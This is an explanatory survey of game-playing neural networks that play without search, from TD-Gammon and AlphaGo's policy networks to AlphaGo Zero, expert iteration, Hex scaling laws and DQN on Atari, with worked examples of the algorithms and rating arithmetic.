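# Strong play by search-free policy networks in chess, Go and video games

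## What it means to play without looking ahead

A policy network is a neural network that takes a position in a game, or the picture on a video-game screen, and outputs a probability for each action open to the player. A program plays by picking the action with the highest probability, waiting for the reply and running the network again. The program never tries out a move to see what would follow. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, uses the same amount of computation in a simple position as in a hard one.

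The strongest chess programs have long relied on search, which means playing through enormous numbers of possible continuations before each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Stockfish, a leading engine, examines 70 million positions a second, while their own AlphaZero, which combines search with a neural network, examines 80 thousand. A policy network without search examines only the position on the board. Since 1992, researchers have built players that use little or no search for backgammon, Go, Atari games, strategy games and chess, and some of them play very well.

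### One position, three choices

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A *state* s is everything about the present that bears on the rest of the game. In chess, that means the positions of the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters. A single video-game frame does not show which way an object is moving, so the input usually holds several recent frames. An *action* a is a move or a button press, and a *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in state s. The *value* v(s) is the expected result from s, with a loss counted here as 0, a draw as ½ and a win as 1. A *transition model* T(s,a) returns the state that follows action a in state s. In a board game, the rules determine that state exactly.

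Take noughts and crosses, with X to move:

```
 O | . | O
---+---+---
 . | X | .
---+---+---
 . | . | X
```

Suppose X has a poorly trained policy network and an equally poor value network. The first two columns of numbers below are invented, and the last gives the true result if O plays perfectly.

| X's move | Policy probability | Value network, right after the move | Result after O's best reply |
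|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Top middle | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Middle left | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Middle right | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 |

The policy alone plays bottom left. A one-ply value lookup (a ply is one move by one player) uses the rules to produce the five boards X can reach, runs the value network on each and picks the move that leads to the highest value. That move is bottom middle, which threatens to complete two lines at once. A two-ply search also plays out O's replies. O completes the top row after every X move except top middle, so the search plays there and holds the draw. In symbols, the three procedures choose the move a that maximises π(a|s), v(T(s,a)) and min over b of v(T(T(s,a),b)) respectively, where b runs over O's replies and v is always X's expected result.

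If the networks were perfect, the disagreement would disappear. A perfect value network would rate the bottom-middle board 0, because O wins from there, and the one-ply lookup would avoid it without deeper search. Search is a way to get good moves from estimates that contain errors, so the strength of a search-free player shows how far training has reduced those errors.

### Monte Carlo tree search

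Chess and Go have far too many continuations for a program to list them all, so it has to choose which to look at. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) lets the networks do the choosing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, gives the division of labour: *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) has the policy output supply a prior over the moves to explore, while the value output predicts the result from each position the search reaches. (Both outputs belong to one network.)

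Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write the procedure out in full for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. For every move a in the tree the program stores a visit count N(a), an average value Q(a) and the policy's prior probability P(a). It then repeats a cycle, called a simulation:

1. *Selection.* Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest score, Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)), where N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. Do the same at the next position, and go on until the line leaves the tree. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N.
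2. *Expansion.* Add the new position to the tree, run the network on it once, and store the policy's probabilities for the moves that lead on from there.
3. *Backup.* Go back along the line to the start. Add one to the visit count of each move on it and fold the new value into each average, from the point of view of the player who made that move.

Suppose the search has run 16 simulations from the noughts-and-crosses position: ten through bottom left with an average of 0.20, five through bottom middle with an average of 0.30, and one through top middle with an average of 0.55. These moves now score 0.43, 0.51 and 0.93 respectively, and the two untried squares score 0.25 each. The next simulation goes through top middle because it has the highest score, even though the policy gave that move only 0.15. The prior strongly influences which moves the search tries early on, but as visits accumulate,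 the scores depend less on the prior and more on the averages.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and, to vary its play, instead picked moves at random in proportion to their visits. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because individual errors tend to cancel across a large subtree, whereas a strict best-reply search carries the largest error up to the root.

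The visit counts also form a probability distribution over moves, usually a better one than the policy started with, and training adjusts the policy network to reproduce it. This is a case of distillation, in which a network learns to approximate in one forward pass what a slower system computed. The same training makes names ambiguous, since "AlphaZero" or "Leela" may mean the whole engine or its network alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) uses "Leela" for the network without tree search.

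### Learning with and without a model

Whether a player searches during the game is a separate question from whether it had a model to learn from. The computer scientists Hester and Stone give the usual definitions, in which a model-free method updates its value estimates directly from experience, while a model-based method learns a model from experience and updates its estimates by planning over it.

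Q-learning is a common model-free method. An agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves Q(s,a), its estimate of the value of taking a in s, towards r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), where a′ ranges over the actions available in s′ and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. The agent doesn't need to predict s′, because it has already reached s′ when it makes the update. A model-based agent can also predict the next state for actions it never took, and learn from those predictions.

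An Atari player trained by Q-learning uses no model in training and no search in play. AlphaZero's policy network can also play without search when taken out of its engine, but every policy target in its training came from a search that used the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three uses of the rules in AlphaZero's search tree: producing the next position, listing the legal moves and recognising the end of the game. MuZero's search uses a learned model for all three, and relies on the actual game only for the legal moves at the root.

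MuZero also shows that "prediction" can mean predicting the next states or predicting only how well things will turn out. NeuroChess, an early neural chess program that Silver and colleagues describe, was trained to predict both the final result and the features of the board two moves later. A plain value network learns to predict only the result. Its 0.90 for the bottom-middle square is a forecast of how the game will turn out, but you can't tell from it which squares will fill up or in what order.

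MuZero lies in between, because it looks ahead through possible sequences of actions but doesn't have to reconstruct the resulting positions. Its search repeatedly applies a dynamics function, which takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and returns the next internal state and a reward. Training requires the internal states to yield the right rewards, policies and values, but not to match the real board or hold enough information to redraw the screen.

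### Degrees of search-free play

"Search-free" covers several procedures, and some of them do consult a consequence.

The simplest form of play without looking ahead uses a single pass through the policy network. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on chess networks, counts the computation as one network evaluation per move. A network trained on a search's visit counts predicts what the search would have chosen, and one trained on human games predicts what a person would have played. In form, neither output is a prediction about the game itself.

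A program can instead estimate an action value for each legal move, which is a prediction of how well that move will turn out. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give their main chess network the current position and a move, and the network returns a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances. The program averages the bands, weighted by these probabilities, to get the move's value. It does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest value, without computing the position that would follow any of them.

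A one-ply value lookup does look one move ahead. The rules supply the exact next position for every legal move, the network rates each position from the opponent's side, and the program picks the one that is worst for the opponent. *Chessformer* multiplies the compute for one evaluation by 20 to cover the legal moves in an average position, and describes that figure as conservative.

Systems that look ahead are easily confused with those that don't. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, class the system of Ruoss and colleagues as a one-ply lookup over the positions reached by legal moves. That description fits a variant that Ruoss and colleagues trained on the values of positions, but not their main network.

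Some programs replace tree search with "a fixed, shallow decoding or beam procedure", and Miłosz and colleagues count these as nearly search-free too. A beam procedure extends a few candidate lines by a set number of steps and discards the rest. If the steps are future moves, this is a small search, and a strict definition of search-free play excludes it. Unlike MCTS, it keeps the same depth and width however difficult the position.

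Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, so an experimenter can let one run for a few extra steps before it has to act. This gives the network more computation, but no rules and no separate model. It is impossible to tell from the design whether the extra steps contain anything like an imagined future. The same doubt applies to a single forward pass through many layers. Ruoss and colleagues remark that transformers, the type of network they use, may learn to spread a step-by-step computation like that of search across their layers. "Search-free" therefore describes how the program uses the network, whatever the network computes internally.

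### Measuring strength

For two-player games the usual measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 means 10/11, or 0.91. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would turn 0.91 into 0.73. It looks like a slip, since BayesElo, the rating program they used, works in powers of ten.)

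Ratings come from fitting this curve to the results of a whole pool of players, so the score they predict for any two players may differ from the actual score. In tests by Miłosz and colleagues, one network was rated 258 points below another, which implies an expected score of 0.18. In 1,000 games between the two, the lower-rated network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730, a score of 0.22.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave all expected scores unchanged. Absolute ratings therefore need a fixed reference point. Ruoss and colleagues set theirs by giving their largest network the rating it had earned in blitz games against bots on Lichess, an online chess site. *Chessformer* used that network's rating to anchor its own tournament, and Miłosz and colleagues used *Chessformer*'s figure to anchor theirs. The absolute ratings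 in all three papers thus depend on one network's games against bots.

Two ratings can't be meaningfully compared without shared opponents or an anchor of this kind. The network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess and 2299 against bots on the same site. Within one pool, a gap of that size would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 97%, but here both ratings belong to the same network. Comparing ratings between games is also unreliable. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in top-level chess, compared with Go or shogi.

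Most Atari games have no opponent to rate against, and their raw points have no common unit. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

If random button-pressing earns 200 points, a human tester 7,000 and the agent 10,400, the agent's human-normalized score is 150%. The tester is not the record holder, so 100% is a modest standard in some games. When the tester barely beats random play, the denominator, which is the gap between their scores, is small and the percentage can become very large. A few such games can raise the mean sharply. MuZero's mean over 57 games was 4,999%, but its median was 2,041%. The median is less affected by extreme scores, though it can hide games in which an agent fails completely.

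Some people hold that an agent unable to simulate the consequences of its actions cannot act with dangerous skill. Experimenters can use games to test the part of that claim about skill, by switching off the search, leaving the network unchanged and counting the wins.

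## Board-game networks with and without search, from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero (1992–2021)

### Backgammon by one-ply lookup

Backgammon programs can't easily calculate far ahead. Players roll dice to race their checkers round the board in opposite directions, and landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. There are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so every ply multiplies the number of continuations by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Early programs therefore had to rely on judging positions well. Human experts either wrote their evaluation rules or supplied recorded games for a network to copy.

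*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its small value network estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a double win. To choose a move, the program looks one ply ahead, evaluating the positions it can reach with the current roll and picking the best. During training it chose moves for both sides this way.

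The network learned by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by means of the one that follows it. Suppose the network puts White's chances at 0.50 and, one ply later, at 0.60. Nobody knows yet who will win, but the later estimate is nearer the end of the game and probably better, so training nudges the earlier one upwards. The change in the network's weights w after step t is

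Δw = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, …, t.

Here Y(t) is the estimate for the position at step t, ∇Y(k) is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k fastest, and α is a small step size. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0.5, the difference of 0.10 counts in full for position t, half for the position before it and a quarter for the one before that. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Over many games, the results influence the estimates for positions progressively closer to the opening.

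Training began from random weights, and the first games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units and only the checker counts as input played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Once Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, TD-Gammon became much stronger than Neurogammon.

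In late 1991, TD-Gammon 1.0 played 51 games against three of the world's best players and lost by 13 points overall, about a quarter of a point per game. Most commercial programs lost well over a point per game against players at that level. For 30 years, experts had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by exposing a checker on a valuable point, but they gave this up after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move. That analysis used rollouts, in which the program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with fresh dice, so simulation contributed to the discovery.

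Version 2.0 added a two-ply search and lost 7 points in 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. These results don't isolate the effect of the second ply, because Tesauro had also trained version 2.0 for much longer, the opponents differed, and a few dozen games with dice involve a lot of luck. The remaining errors are more informative. Kit Woolsey, a top player of the day, rated TD-Gammon above himself in complex positions where "judgment, not calculation, is the key", and below a careful human in technical endings that a person can work out. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of the endgame errors.

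A one-ply lookup worked for TD-Gammon even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more and good moves can differ by much less. Tesauro's explanation is that the candidate positions for any one roll are very similar, so the network's errors are about the same for all of them and it still ranks them correctly.

Backgammon also suited the method because, with dice, a small change in the position usually changes the chances of winning only slightly. In a game without chance, a single move can turn a win into a loss, and Tesauro presumed that the values in such games would be harder to learn. He also remarked that TD-Gammon did not need to learn a "forward model" of what its actions do, since the rules determine the next position exactly. TD-Gammon used this exact one-step prediction for every move it considered, but made no long-range predictions.

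### Go without reading ahead

Go seemed the game least likely to yield to this kind of judgement. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory and capture enemy groups. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but counting stones is little help in Go, and nobody had found a good substitute. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) recall that many researchers thought it impossible to represent and learn an evaluation function for the game. The best programs avoided the problem by using MCTS with rollouts, in which the program played quick, partly random games to the end.

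Several groups had already built systems that predicted experts' moves with up to 41% accuracy, but these systems played poorly on their own. Van der Werf and colleagues' 2003 network kept losing to the traditional program GNU Go, and they concluded that a local move predictor was "not sufficient to play a strong game".

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network that chose the expert's move in 41.1% of positions from professional games and 44.4% of positions from strong players' games on the KGS server. The network beat GNU Go in 85% to 91% of games. Clark and Storkey had seen two reasons why it might play badly despite its accuracy. The network and its opponents would create positions that experts seldom reach, and a program that finds the expert's move half the time can still lose every game because of its other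 moves.

Maddison and colleagues went further, training a 12-layer network on 160,000 KGS games. It predicted 55% of the moves. One team member, a strong amateur (6 dan), predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The table shows how the search-free networks, including AlphaGo's 2016 policy network, performed against programs that search.

| Policy network, one forward pass per move | Opponent | Games won |
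|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | GNU Go | 85–91% |
| | Fuego, 10 seconds a move | 12–14% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 12 layers | GNU Go | 97% |
| | Pachi, 10,000 rollouts a move | 47% |
| | Pachi, 100,000 rollouts a move | 11% |
| | Fuego, 100,000 rollouts a move | 13% |
| AlphaGo's policy network after self-play | Pachi, 100,000 rollouts a move | 85% |

In tests by Maddison and colleagues, networks that predicted moves more accurately also played better. A small three-layer network predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go, a wider one predicted 48% and won 62%, and the full network predicted 55% and won 97%. But accuracy alone doesn't determine strength. A smaller network by Clark and Storkey predicted only 36.8% of moves in professional games, yet beat GNU Go about 70% of the time. They suspected that it played well because its input left out the previous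 moves. Experts often reply close to the last move, so a network that receives the last move can predict many moves by learning little more than that habit. An earlier network by Sutskever and Nair had dropped from 34.6% to 21.8% accuracy without this input. Maddison and colleagues did supply recent moves, and their large network played better than Clark and Storkey's, so even if this input harms small networks, it didn't prevent a large one from playing well.

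Calling Maddison and colleagues' network search-free also needs some qualification, because ordinary code worked out some consequences of each possible move before the network ran. For every empty point, the input included how many stones a move there would capture, how many liberties (adjacent empty points) the new stone would have, and whether the move would win a ladder, a long forced chase. Clark and Storkey's input described only the current position. The extra features may not matter much. Maddison and colleagues expected qualitatively similar results without the ladder input, and AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0% of moves with all its features and 55.7% with only the board and the move history. However, a small gain in accuracy can make a network much stronger.

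Adding search to the 12-layer network made it much stronger. The combination beat the network alone in 87% of games with 100,000 rollouts per move, and in 68% with 10,000. Without search, the network sometimes played as if it misjudged whether a large group of stones would survive, and Maddison and colleagues note that search is particularly good at such whole-board questions.

### AlphaGo's policy networks

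Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began in the same way, with a 13-layer network trained on 30 million positions from KGS. They then improved it by reinforcement learning. The network played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game training shifted the weights ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

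for every move a it had made in a position s, where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. All the moves of a won game thus become more probable and all the moves of a lost game less so, including the bad moves in wins and the good ones in losses. Over enough games these mistakes average out, because good moves turn up more often in games that end in victory.

This network beat the one it had started from in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and ranked as a 2-dan amateur. By the Elo formula, an 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan.

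This result bears on whether skilled play needs lookahead, because the network used no search in play or in training. However, it started by imitating the moves of people who read ahead, so it may have absorbed some of the results of their reading. The improvement from imitation to 85% came from training on wins and losses alone.

The full AlphaGo added MCTS to a policy network and a value network. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and, in October 2015, beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional, 5–0. The weaker imitation network guided the search better than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because human players' choices spread over several promising moves, which gives the search alternatives to test, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

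Silver and colleagues trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the stronger policy network had played against itself. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as looking ahead by playing out many games from the position with that policy network, and it took about 1/15,000 of the computation.

### Search inside the training loop

AlphaGo's policy networks learned without search. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used search to produce the moves from which the network learned. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it one network with two outputs, a vector p of move probabilities and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It started from random weights and used no human games. The input held only the stones and their recent history, without the hand-computed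 consequences of earlier networks. The training loop goes as follows:

1. *Search.* The program plays a game against itself. In every position the network guides an MCTS of 1,600 simulations, with some random noise in the prior at the root so that every legal move has a chance.
2. *Policy target.* The program converts the visit counts into probabilities π(a), proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves τ is 1, and the program picks its moves in proportion to the visits. After that τ is close to 0, so nearly all the probability falls on the most visited move.
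3. *Value target.* When the game ends, every position in it receives a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. *Training.* The trainer draws positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. *Repeat.* The new network, with search, plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

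Training minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights and c is 0.0001. The last term discourages large weights. For a rough example, suppose the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits, while the network had given them 40%, 40% and 20%. The network had also rated the position at 0.2, and the player to move won. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the policy term is 0.99. The policy term can't fall to zero. Its minimum for these visits is 0.80, which the network reaches when its probabilities equal those of the search.

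As the network learns from the search's improvements, the next search starts from better candidate moves and position evaluations, and can improve on them again. Playing strength can't settle whether a network trained on the results of so many searches still acts without foresight.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves in KGS positions with 60.4% accuracy and remained better at this than the self-taught network. But when both used the same kind of search, the self-taught network played better within 24 hours of training.

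AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to Go, chess and shogi. It dropped the 55% test and kept updating a single network. Its value output estimated the expected result, because chess games can end in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues later tested AlphaZero's chess networks without search.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same scheme as AlphaGo Zero and called it expert iteration. A network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a tree search, the "expert", and each new apprentice then guides a stronger expert. By their account, their first version, which had only policy networks, appeared after the AlphaGo Zero paper was submitted but before it was published. They say they had also developed their value networks before that paper came out, but published them later.

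Anthony and colleagues tested the scheme on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They used only about a 100,000th of AlphaGo Zero's training computation, but they examined parts of the loop separately. In one experiment they trained two networks on the same 100,000 positions. One learned to predict only the move the search had chosen, and the other learned to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the search divides its visits between them, so the second network's training penalizes confusing them only slightly and gives more weight to positions where the choice matters.

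After training on three further batches of 100,000 positions, the second network played about as well as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move, while the network ran only once. But the search was fairly weak because it used random rollouts and no neural guidance. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the same search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original. Doubling the original search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%.

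They also compared expert iteration with the reinforcement learning that AlphaGo had used for its policy network. Starting from the same network, expert iteration produced stronger policies sooner and with less variation between runs. Search during training therefore helped in Hex, even when the resulting network played without it. Reinforcement learning also improved the network, though more slowly, so search wasn't necessary for learning.

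### How much AlphaGo Zero lost without search

Silver and colleagues included the AlphaGo Zero network without search in their final tournament. The network came from a larger training run of 40 days and 29 million games.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

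The bare network is rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which gives it an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(89/400)), or about 37%, in games between the two. AlphaGo Fan searched for five seconds per move on 176 graphics processors. By this measure, a single forward pass was nearly as strong as a search that had beaten the professional Fan Hui 5–0 two years before. The rating comes from games between programs, so it is only indirect evidence of how the network would have fared against him.

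With search, the same network gains 2,130 rating points. That gap implies odds of 10^(2130/400), or about 211,000 to 1, so the bare network should score roughly one point in 211,000 games. Nobody played anywhere near that many games. A rating system calculates such gaps by linking players through opponents of intermediate strength, and 2,130 points is a little over five links of 400 points, each with odds of 10 to 1. Small errors in the assumed odds multiply along the chain. If the true odds at each link were 8 to 1, the total would fall to about 64,000 to 1. The rating gap therefore shows that the player with search would win practically every game, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how rarely it would lose.

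Part of the 2,130-point gap comes from searching more than ten times as long in the tournament as in training. Each training search ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, while the tournament allowed five seconds per move. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the network had failed to learn from its training searches.

### Trading search for training in Hex

A designer can use computation to train a network or to search with it during the game. TD-Gammon was an early example of using it for training, as Tesauro pointed out. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate at which one can replace the other.

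Jones chose Hex because its rules stay the same on any size of board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Every agent played every other agent for the same board size 1,024 times. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and measured how far each agent fell short of it. The best agents matched MoHex.

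Between beginner's play and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of its games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Strength rose smoothly, with no jump to suggest that the networks had suddenly discovered a decisive principle.

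All these agents used a 64-node search in both training and matches. Jones then took snapshots of the agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search in matches from one node to 512. With ten times more training compute, an agent could reach the same strength using about 15 times less compute in play. For example, an agent that needs 225 units of compute per move to reach a given rating would need 15 units with ten times the training and one unit with a hundred times. The reduction stops at a search of a single node, which amounts to running the network once on the current position.

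The rate surprised Jones, who had expected a given gain in strength to take far less computation during play than in training. He suggests that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve the network over all the positions it might meet. Training is done only once, though, and benefits every move of every later game.

There is little reason to trust this rate for Go. Jones measured it on one small Hex board, with searches of at most 512 nodes and with perfect play within reach, where further search eventually has nothing left to improve. He also warns that the smooth scaling might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. If the rate did hold for Go, replacing AlphaGo Zero's search of 1,600 simulations with a single evaluation would take about 530 times the training compute, assuming a network of the same size. On the same machines, the 40-day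 run would take about 58 years.

Later work supports some of Jones's findings more than others. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, so that result is less likely to be specific to Hex. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses one of Jones's networks and fits the benefit of extra search with a curve that changes slope. This agrees with his observation that the gains from search level off, so a single exchange rate is only an approximation over the range he tested.

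The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. When Jones rated every agent by its games against one top player instead of the whole pool, the gain from ten times the compute rose from 510 points to 600. He states that a 2,000-point gap means the weaker player wins one game in a million, but the standard formula gives one in 100,000.

Even within Hex, Jones's exchange rate applies only to search used during play. Every network in the experiment had learned from games played with a 64-node search, so the rate cannot be used to estimate the effect of removing search from training as well.

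## Atari agents that learn no model of the game (2013–2020)

The Hex networks in Jones's experiment all learned from searches. Agents for the Atari 2600, a games console of the late 1970s, show how well a network can play without search during training or play. Unlike TD-Gammon, they don't use the rules to look even one step ahead, because they estimate the value of each joystick action directly from the screen.

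In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven games from the screen, the score, a game-over signal and the list of possible actions. They recall that many researchers had doubted this would work. Early attempts to repeat the success of the backgammon program TD-Gammon in chess, Go and draughts had gone less well, so many believed that backgammon was a special case. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could become unstable.

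### Deep Q-learning

DQN takes as input the last four frames it has received, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs a value Q(s,a) for every action in a single forward pass. The agent takes the action with the highest value and repeats it for four frames (three in Space Invaders). During training, it chooses all its actions at random at first, and the share of random actions later falls to one in ten.

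Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s,a;θ))², where y is the usual Q-learning target, computed with an older copy of the weights, θ⁻:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′;θ⁻).

If the game has ended, y is just the reward r.

Suppose the network values firing at 2.0. The agent fires, gains a reward of 1 and reaches a screen where the best action has a value of 3.0. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the estimate was 1.97 too low. If the update closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 2.197. The same network produces all the estimates, so this update also changes the values of similar screens. That lets the agent handle screens it has never seen, but it can also make accurate estimates worse.

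Two devices keep the learning stable. The *replay memory* stores the latest million frames of experience, and each update uses a random sample from it. Learning from the frames in order would be inefficient, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. It could also create a feedback loop, in which an agent that currently tends to move left collects mostly frames from the left side of the screen and learns only about that side. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN performed much worse without replay. Mnih and colleagues added the second device, the *target network*, in their 2015 version. It holds the older weights θ⁻ fixed for thousands of steps, so the target doesn't change with every update.

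### How reward travels backwards

An agent might face a long corridor with a reward of 1 at the end and none before it. At first, all its value estimates are zero. When it first reaches the reward, only the value of the last step rises. With a discount factor of 0.99, later updates raise the value of the step before it towards 0.99 and the one before that towards about 0.98. A step 100 decisions before the reward ends up with a value of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Each update uses only a stored transition and the network's own estimate for the next state, so the agent can learn the value of entering the corridor without predicting any frames.

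In the submarine game Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues found that the network's predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The network had learned to anticipate the reward, but it did not predict what the screen would show.

The discount also limits how far ahead the agent anticipates rewards. At 60 frames a second and four frames per decision, 100 decisions take less than seven seconds. A reward one minute away is 900 decisions ahead, so it counts for about 0.01% of its value.

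### What DQN achieved

The 2013 agent used the same network design and learning settings for all seven games and trained on each for 10 million frames. The human figures are a skilled player's median scores after about two hours of play on each game. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
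| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues attribute the three lowest results to the games' need for long-term strategy. Their training method may also have contributed. It counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, so the agent could not tell a large reward from a small one.

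Later work tested DQN on many more games, and on some it learned almost nothing. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports its average scores after 200 million frames. DQN averaged 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human reference score is 4,753. It averaged 132 in the detective game Private Eye, compared with 69,571 for the human reference, and 50 in Venture, compared with 1,188.

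Several improvements raised scores in the other games without adding a model. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a method that replays surprising transitions more often, and it beat ordinary replay in 41 of 49 games. Rainbow combined this with five other changes, including learning a whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the mean. Another change was to add up several steps of actual reward before using an estimate, which spreads reward to earlier states faster. R2D2 added a recurrent network, which gives the agent some memory. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that R2D2 passed the human baseline in 52 of 57 games, while MuZero, which uses a learned model and search, passed it in 51. With ample training data, an agent could therefore match MuZero on this count without a model, though the count doesn't measure how high the scores were. In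 the games where the two agents fell short, they often failed to learn at all.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeats random trial

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through rooms full of ladders, ropes and deadly skulls. The first points come from a key in the first room, which Lintunen and Machado estimate takes about 70 decisions to reach. Until the agent finds some reward, every Q-learning target is 0 + 0.99 × 0, so there is no value to pass back to earlier states.

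If exactly one of the console's 18 actions were right at each of the 70 decisions, random play would reach the key with probability 18^−70, or about 10^−88. The real probability is much higher, because different actions often have the same effect and more than one route works. But even if half the actions were good enough at every step, the probability would be only 2^−70, or about 1 in 10^21. A training run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions. At that rate, even if a new attempt began at every decision, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 in 24 trillion.

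This calculation overstates the difficulty, because an agent that steps the wrong way can often turn back. Rainbow averaged 40 points in Lintunen and Machado's comparison, so it did occasionally find a reward. But an agent learns little from one lucky success about how to pass the first level, which requires visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms.

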